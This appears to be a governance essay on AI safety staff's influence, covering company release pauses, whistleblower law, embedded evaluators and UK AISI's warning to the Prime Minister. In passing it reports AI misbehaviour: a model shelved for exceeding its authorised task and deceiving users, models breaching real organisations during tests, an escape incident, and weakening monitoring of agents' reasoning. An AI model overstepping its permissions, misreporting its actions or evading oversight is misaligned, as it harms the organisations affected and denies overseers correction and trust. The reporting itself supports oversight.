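On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and the company's programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

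Jain also described a conflict between persistence and obedience. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but a persistent model can also go on without permission. The people who wanted a more useful product and those who wanted a more obedient one were probably arguing about the same behaviour. The safety standard prevailed, although OpenAI could have advertised the improved persistence at its developer conference the following day.

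No known accident involving GPT-6.1 Astra forced the decision, and the September escape involved a different model. But the decision was easier because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which meant OpenAI lost an improvement rather than its main product. It was also easier because OpenAI was in a pause it had announced three days earlier, and releasing a more deceptive model then would have been hard to defend.

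#### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic stopped this work six months after it had withdrawn its general promise to pause, so a company can evidently pause without a rule requiring it. The halt to cyber evaluations removed one danger but left the company knowing less about others.

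### Decision rights or executive discretion?

Safety staff may have gained real decision rights in 2026, or executives may simply have stopped work after embarrassing incidents while keeping the power to restart it whenever they liked. The formal documents favour the second explanation. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and OpenAI has promised to slow or stop its work "whenever we find" an unacceptable risk, which leaves the company to decide whether such a risk exists. Anthropic's change of policy shows that a developer can also rewrite a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient.

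The timing supports the same conclusion. Most of the stops came after a model had misbehaved, often outside the company, and the training pauses lasted only weeks. An executive with no special concern for safety might have done the same, since a company that cannot contain its own models risks lawsuits, angry customers and government attention.

But executives did face a constraint. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold for ten days after announcing the other pause, and restarted it only when new requirements were in place. Safety and security staff were the obvious people to write and check those requirements. An executive could have ignored them, but only by contradicting a public statement while employees, reporters and two attorneys general were paying attention. This constraint will weaken as people lose interest in the incidents.

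The rule on monitoring alerts is closer to a decision right in the strict sense, because staff can stop a run without first persuading the chief executive, and the rule specifies what to do when they are unsure. But it applies only to one dangerous event, not to a programme of research or a commercial launch. The research team also shares the decision, so the people whose experiment is at stake help decide whether it continues.

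OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release is the best evidence that safety staff can influence a commercial decision. It fits the test for influence better than the training pauses do, because OpenAI had planned the release and dropped it after its own tests. But the argument inside the company isn't known, so it is unclear whether Jain's team changed the decision by recommending cancellation when Altman wanted to launch, or supplied him with reasons after he had already lost confidence in the model.

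The case also bears on the prediction that a right to delay a release will matter mainly where the people who want the release do not control the safety unit's money and careers. OpenAI's safety staff lack that protection, yet the company cancelled a launch. The prediction allows for occasional exceptions, so one cancellation in a year of incidents does not refute it. A second cancellation would be stronger evidence if it came after a year with few incidents, when OpenAI had no older model to sell instead and a competitor was about to release something better.

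## What happens when company safety staff seek allies outside?

A safety researcher who loses an argument at work can accept the decision, keep objecting or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman called resigning "exit" and objecting "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how customers, members and employees react when an organisation gets worse. Voice includes complaining to a manager and appealing to the press or a legislature. Some people use both, resigning so that they can speak in public.

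Hirschman argued that exit can make voice stronger or weaker. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but they no longer have to listen once that person has gone. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway. The customers who would have complained loudest sent their goods by lorry instead, and the railway could rely on public money, so losing them did little to improve its service.

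A resignation at an AI company can help or hurt the colleagues who remain. It may attract journalists and legislators who take up their cause, and it makes the next threat to resign more believable. But it removes someone who knew the systems and would have spoken at the next meeting. Eight people known for their safety concerns, including Jan Leike, had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Their departures left colleagues who shared their views with fewer allies in the next dispute.

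Safety staff who stay at a company also risk losing influence. Hirschman described officials who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to see objecting as their usual role, which made their objections easy to ignore. A safety researcher who objects to every launch could end up in the same position.

### The price of speaking after leaving

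Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing money if they wanted to remain free to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and so risked losing nearly $2m in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Sam Altman later said that in May the company had removed the clauses requiring silence and those letting it cancel stock options it had already granted.

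OpenAI evidently wanted those terms until outsiders learned of them, so this is one of the clearest cases of outside pressure changing a company's decision. The concession was also small, since OpenAI only had to give up a threat, not delay a product or reassign any chips. The change made later warnings easier but did not itself make any model safer.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as quoted by The Hill. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

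The signatories wanted companies to stop prohibiting criticism about risk and to tolerate open criticism that revealed no trade secrets. They also asked for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators. OpenAI told the New York Post (2024) that it had a record of releasing products only after the necessary safeguards were in place.

The letter is not known to have changed any release or training run. It may have had more effect on legislation. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but most of what the signatories feared was legal. Legislators in California and Washington later wrote bills to address that gap, though they might have done so anyway.

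### Resignations and testimony in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. KJZZ reported that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his decision. His warning reached legislators who had paid little attention to the field. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to bring outside evaluators into the company.

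Coxon's resignation may have hastened that promise, but Anthropic had other reasons to make it. Its models had breached three organisations, and it was already working with outside reviewers. Nobody has published an account of what Amodei intended before Coxon left.

Former staff can also help legislators ask better questions. In a statement to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Kokotajlo said he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had already sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and demanded documents by 1 October (Reuters, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

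Five days later Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified to the New York City Council. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered questions under oath. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that all but Meta had agreed to appear only after she threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear even after receiving a subpoena.

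The threat of a subpoena clearly changed the companies' decision to attend, but it is harder to find a decision about a model that the testimony changed. The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch" for AI (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If they meant the September pause in training, OpenAI had ended it a month earlier.

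These requests may have more influence in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and signalled that they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A committee with subpoena power can obtain internal messages that a former employee would have no right to take.

### An open letter signed by the bosses

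The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on its first day. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

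Amodei signed it along with two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) also names the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the next day OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter and the number of signatories had risen to 1,224. Willison later counted 1,324.

With so many senior signatories, the letter was a joint appeal by staff and executives to a government that could bind their competitors too, rather than a protest against management. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first day's signatories, nearly a quarter, hid their names even though a chief executive had signed. Some may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the letter, or wanted to avoid publicity.

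The letter's requests had not been met by early October, when Dugan wrote that the United States had brushed aside calls for global governance of AI. There is also little sign that the letter slowed the companies. OpenAI paused training in August and September after incidents of its own. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

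The endorsements did give staff a public position to cite in later arguments. Whether anyone has used one to change a decision is unknown.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident.

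The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers may not retaliate for such reports or use a contract to prevent them. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

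Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. A tester whose manager ignores a warning therefore has a way to reach the board.

SB 53 would protect a tester who told the attorney general that her company was about to release a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. It would not protect her if she told a journalist instead, nor would it protect a product designer who discovered and reported the same problem. Other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but that may not help the designer if the release is legal.

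A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would reach further. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

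Protection from retaliation is weaker when nobody can establish why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that employees who stay will notice this.

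### Outside investigators at OpenAI

Staff can also find allies in independent evaluators, which companies invite in. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research study whether AI systems could escape human control, and Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. If one of these groups confirms an internal team's findings, managers may find the warning harder to dismiss.

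In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that a model might commit sabotage. METR received an unredacted copy, interviewed staff, and read a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. This gave the internal critics a knowledgeable reader outside the company.

An evaluator still depends on the company for access. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but developers supply the models and computing credits it needs. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power as lopsided for this reason.

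After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there were so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The Decoder reports that METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

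Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, that apart from any redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Two weeks later, Senator Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" when he opened his inquiry, and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. He may have been referring to OpenAI's own account, or to details that mattered to him but not to the investigators' conclusions.

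Outside investigators rely on company staff who know where to look. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI dismissed both that autumn, along with a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak said a manager told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job".

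OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company has not said what information it says they mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

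SB 53 may offer the three little help with their conversations with METR, because METR is not among the recipients the act lists. Korbak believes the real reason was his internal warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Those warnings could qualify under the act if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger.

Wang said remaining employees would conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. In April 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers, one of them from the Superalignment team, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

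### Did the companies deliver embedded evaluators?

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can follow a model's development, instead of testing a finished version from outside. Amodei promised this kind of access on 12 September, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI followed on 16 November. The table shows the main arrangements.

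| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six people with office space, company laptops and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | A narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
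| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request confidential redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and records from that run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, documents and researchers | Nothing about models used only internally |
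| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic largely kept its promise to the evaluator METR. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, but it can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

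Anthropic's choice of Accenture as the first named embedded evaluator is more questionable. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

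OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluation researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before a substantive conversation, so that employee cannot confidentially bypass a manager by going to Apollo.

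Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but still welcomes the programme as a voluntary start with credible partners.

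OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that embedded evaluation has no settled standards. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. A longer assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, is meant to cover how test results affect release decisions. That would be the most relevant evidence so far on whether safety staff have influence at OpenAI.

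### Confidentiality or disclosure?

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety work private. Researchers argue more frankly when they don't expect to read their words in a newspaper. A product team that fears leaks may stop showing bad results to the safety team, which would then hear about problems too late to change anything. OpenAI says spirited internal debates happen every day and depend on a high degree of trust.

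Disclosure can also increase the danger. When METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress on 5 November, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining what was driving the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR's review began before the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the newer terms.

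Evaluators can also be targets of theft. Attackers stole a key for public models from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Critics answer that the company decides what counts as confidential, and that information about a model's dangers is often also commercially valuable. Orderly internal debate works only if people can object without risking their jobs and their objections reach someone able to act on them. When either condition fails, confidentiality mainly protects the decision from scrutiny. The public also has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

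The company's case for secrecy is strongest when it is protecting training methods that a rival could copy. It is much weaker for test failures, the dates when managers learned of them, and broken commitments. An employee can usually describe these without explaining how to build a better model, and outsiders need this information to judge whether the company acts on warnings.

METR's estimate is harder to deal with, because the evidence for how fast Anthropic is progressing may also reveal ways to speed up. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the estimate. Competitors would learn nothing new, and Anthropic's own safety staff could cite the result in their next argument with management.

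## How did Britain's institute gain influence in government?

Safety specialists in government also have to persuade leaders who can ignore them, and UK AISI has been unusually good at this. It has worked under three prime ministers from two parties since 2023, and the latest, Andy Burnham, quoted its warning to Parliament in November 2026. It gained this influence without any legal power over AI companies.

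### A taskforce close to the Prime Minister

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100m in initial funding. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. At first, ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt these models as well as make them safe.

The following month Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at Downing Street. He recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. The government had already announced the taskforce by then, so the meeting cannot have been the institute's only origin, but it may explain why Sunak turned the taskforce towards safety.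 If so, the institute owes part of its early standing to the companies whose models it tests.

In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build AI that people could not control. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, so he did not have to win over several layers of officials first.

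Sunak then hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On its second day the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said this gave the taskforce a "permanent footing" and promised investment for the rest of the decade. AI companies, other governments, university researchers and British technology trade groups all welcomed the institute that day. Their praise committed them to nothing, but Carpenter found similarly varied supporters behind the strongest American agencies.

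### Hiring outside the usual routine

The institute needed researchers who could earn far more at an AI company. Civil service departments normally hire through open competitions and tie salaries to grade, which makes it slow to recruit people whom OpenAI also wants. The AI Security Institute says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government".

The institute received special treatment in hiring and pay. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rules on fair and open hiring, supported a faster route for urgent specialist appointments. The institute added a technical allowance to ordinary civil service salaries. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judged that the institute had brought top technical talent into government even though it still paid less than the private sector.

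The institute's staff gave ministers tests of AI models that they could not get from the rest of Whitehall. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Under Hickson's theory, a unit that is hard to replace gains power. But the institute also depended on its patrons for allowances and faster hiring, which a less interested government could let lapse.

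### Surviving the 2024 election

After Labour won the general election of July 2024, the new government kept the institute despite its close links to Sunak and promised to strengthen it. Labour had pledged in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By November the government also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which the institute called "a critical step towards giving us the power and independence required".

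The institute's survival fits the prediction, based on Carpenter's work, that a body with varied supporters will outlast its patron, but it is a weak test of that prediction. Keir Starmer's government had campaigned for tougher rules than Sunak's, and the institute was cheap and could not force companies to do anything, so hardly anyone had a reason to attack it. The arrival of a new leader who disliked its purpose, as happened in the United States, would be a better test.

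### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The change brought it new work and partners. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess the risks of frontier models.

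The institute's remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech. When the institute launched in 2023, the government said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle later said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counted as bias.

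Ministers and the institute played down the change. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and Hogarth said, in a statement quoted by Raywood, that its focus had been on security "from the start". His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement but closer to what the staff had been doing. In 2024 they had tests in five areas, and only one, effects on society, was far from security. Some of the work on society continued, and in June 2026 the institute published a test of whether AI systems say they are AI when a user asks.

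The remit also still covered the danger of losing control of AI, although "security" usually suggests protection against an attacker. Kyle wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (*Letter AI Security Institute*). Without that part of its remit, the institute would have had little basis for the letter it sent Burnham in 2026.

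Critics worried more about the new partners. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. AI Now, an American research group, considers such use a security risk in itself, because the models have weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The partnership's stated purpose was to assess risks, which partly answers the objection. But if the armed forces want to use a model, they may not welcome a report that it is unsafe.

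A similar conflict already existed in the institute's own department, DSIT. When DSIT announced the institute's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. The department therefore wanted Anthropic as a business partner while its institute looked for faults in Anthropic's models. This gives ministers a reason to prefer findings that attract little attention, though it does not show that the institute softened any result.

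People harmed by biased systems also lost a possible ally with unusual technical skill. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights still found the legal framework for AI "patchy and confused", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*.

The exchange was probably good for the institute. Wilson argued that agency heads avoid tasks that bring quarrels, and few subjects cause more political quarrels than bias and free speech. By contrast, almost every politician wants protection from terrorists and hackers. The new name may also have protected the institute's work with Washington, since it came days after a summit in Paris where the American government complained of excessive attention to AI safety.

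### People who could reach Downing Street

The institute has often chosen leaders who already knew how to reach the top of government. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office. Adam Beaumont, an interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications for British intelligence. Henry de Zoete, now one of its two directors, had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

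Jade Leung gave the institute its closest connection to the Prime Minister while she was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. As adviser, she also had to promote the AI industry. The Cabinet Office credits her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones. A prime minister may pay more attention to warnings from an adviser who also wants AI to succeed, but that adviser may find it harder to recommend costly restrictions.

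She left both posts at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Two months later the institute's directors still had Burnham's attention, so their access did not depend entirely on one person holding both posts.

The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers. Their work overlapped in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

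Ministers then told business leaders in an open letter that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. The head of the NCSC published his own warning alongside the letter, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports.

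Anthropic had already said publicly that the model was dangerous, so ministers might have written to businesses even without the institute's test. The test let them rely on their own government's evidence instead of a company's publicity. This is also weak evidence against the prediction that sharing an area of responsibility weakens an agency. UK AISI tested the model and the NCSC told businesses how to protect themselves, and neither seems to have been weakened.

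### The international network

Britain used its early start to help other countries build similar bodies. It agreed partnerships with the United States and Singapore at the institute's launch, and the British and American institutes later tested several models together. By November 2024 there were ten equivalent bodies elsewhere, and they formed an international network. UK AISI also provided the staff who coordinated the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from 30 countries. It gave away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

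Britain's institute can spread its influence abroad without a treaty through Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. A government that uses Inspect can repeat a British test and compare the results, and its staff get used to British ways of measuring danger. Some leading AI developers use Inspect too.

The Mythos test increased other countries' interest in the institute. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners in a field that the United States and China dominate. The AI Security Institute agreed to cooperate more closely with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany in June.

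The network helps the institute at home because ministers can present it as a British success abroad. That gives them a reason to keep funding the institute even when they don't need its advice on a particular decision. But the network cannot make its members act, and their agreements and joint tests do not bind AI companies.

### What the money covers

The published sums are hard to compare because they cover different periods and may overlap.

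| When announced | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m | Initial funding, with no stated end | Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 2025 | £240m | Not stated, but probably several years | UK AISI |
| Current budget | About £66m | One financial year | UK AISI |
| October 2026 | £120m | Not stated | UK AISI |
| 2026 Budget | £500m | Not stated | Testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils |

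The £240m figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. At the current rate of spending, that sum would last just over three and a half years, so it almost certainly covers several years. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the institute was backed by £360m of government money. That is close to the taskforce's £100m plus the £240m, and it cannot include the £120m promised five months later.

The £120m would be a clear gain for the institute, but how large a gain depends on the period it covers, which is not stated. It would nearly triple the institute's funding if spent in one year on top of the existing budget, or add about 45 per cent if spread over four years.

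The £500m in the Budget is less informative because 10 Downing Street has not said how much of it will pay for testing models. Downing Street says the £500m is on top of £200m from the last Spending Review. That £200m may include some of the institute's £240m.

### The letter of 29 November

AI was "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he became Prime Minister in July 2026, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. His interest had grown by September, when he gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

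In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. He asked what their own research showed, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do.

UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, dated their four-page letter the next day. The Prime Minister's Office published it at 3.24 pm on Monday 30 November. Burnham read from it that day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. At 7.49 pm his office published his own letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

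The directors' main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more powerful one without human involvement, and the new system then does the same. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted by The Straits Times. The business site Inc. Russia summarised the evidence, much of which came from the companies:

- In August 2026 Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February.
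- The average OpenAI researcher managed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September the agents' work at OpenAI would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, if the company had charged itself its normal prices and left out pay in shares.

Danger could come well before full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

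The directors also warned that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A body that mainly tests models just before release could therefore learn of a danger very late. This warning also supported widening the institute's remit to cover research inside companies as well as finished products. The directors planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring models, openness about automated research and managing risk.

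The letter described its writers as "highly uncertain" and acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and that AI systems might continue to struggle with ambiguous experimental results. Many of the figures were the developers' own estimates, which the institute could not fully check. The institute does have independent evidence on hacking. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in less than five.

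Burnham told the committee that the world was at a "tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" at the November 2027 summit. The compact would have four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He said the world could not wait until then to act, and Downing Street promised that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami.

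### Did the letter or the cyberattack move him?

Burnham told the committee that AI tools had enabled the attack on the DWP, though investigators did not yet know who was responsible. He therefore had two reasons to talk about AI that Monday. The measures he announced give some indication of which reason prompted each.

| Measure or statement | More likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation of the attack and a review of all departments' cyber defences | The attack | They concern the incident and the government's own computers |
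| An amendment requiring a review of whether a planned cyber law should cover government services | The attack | It responds to a government service going offline |
| The warning about recursive self-improvement | The institute | The attack gave no reason to raise this subject |
| The G20 principles on control, openness and independent checks | The institute, perhaps with company leaders | They closely match its planned standards |
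| The Cabinet committee | Either or both | It will deal with AI's opportunities as well as its dangers |

Burnham would probably have promised better cyber defences even without the institute, but he would have had much less reason to tell MPs about AI systems that build their successors. If the attack hadn't happened, he might have kept the letter private or waited for a quieter week. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted by The Week, thought it had taken both to get him "truly exercised" about AI.

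The letter may matter less than the conversations before it. Burnham had called the heads of two AI companies the day before the letter's date, and Downing Street says he had been talking to the institute "over recent days". The directors may have written down advice that he had already accepted and wanted to use in public. If so, their influence would have come from their private access.

Other factors also contributed. Company researchers had been warning of disaster since September, the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and the Bank of England had just raised concerns about frontier models. Politico's Andrew McDonald, also quoted by The Week, thought Downing Street wanted to show that it had the issue under control.

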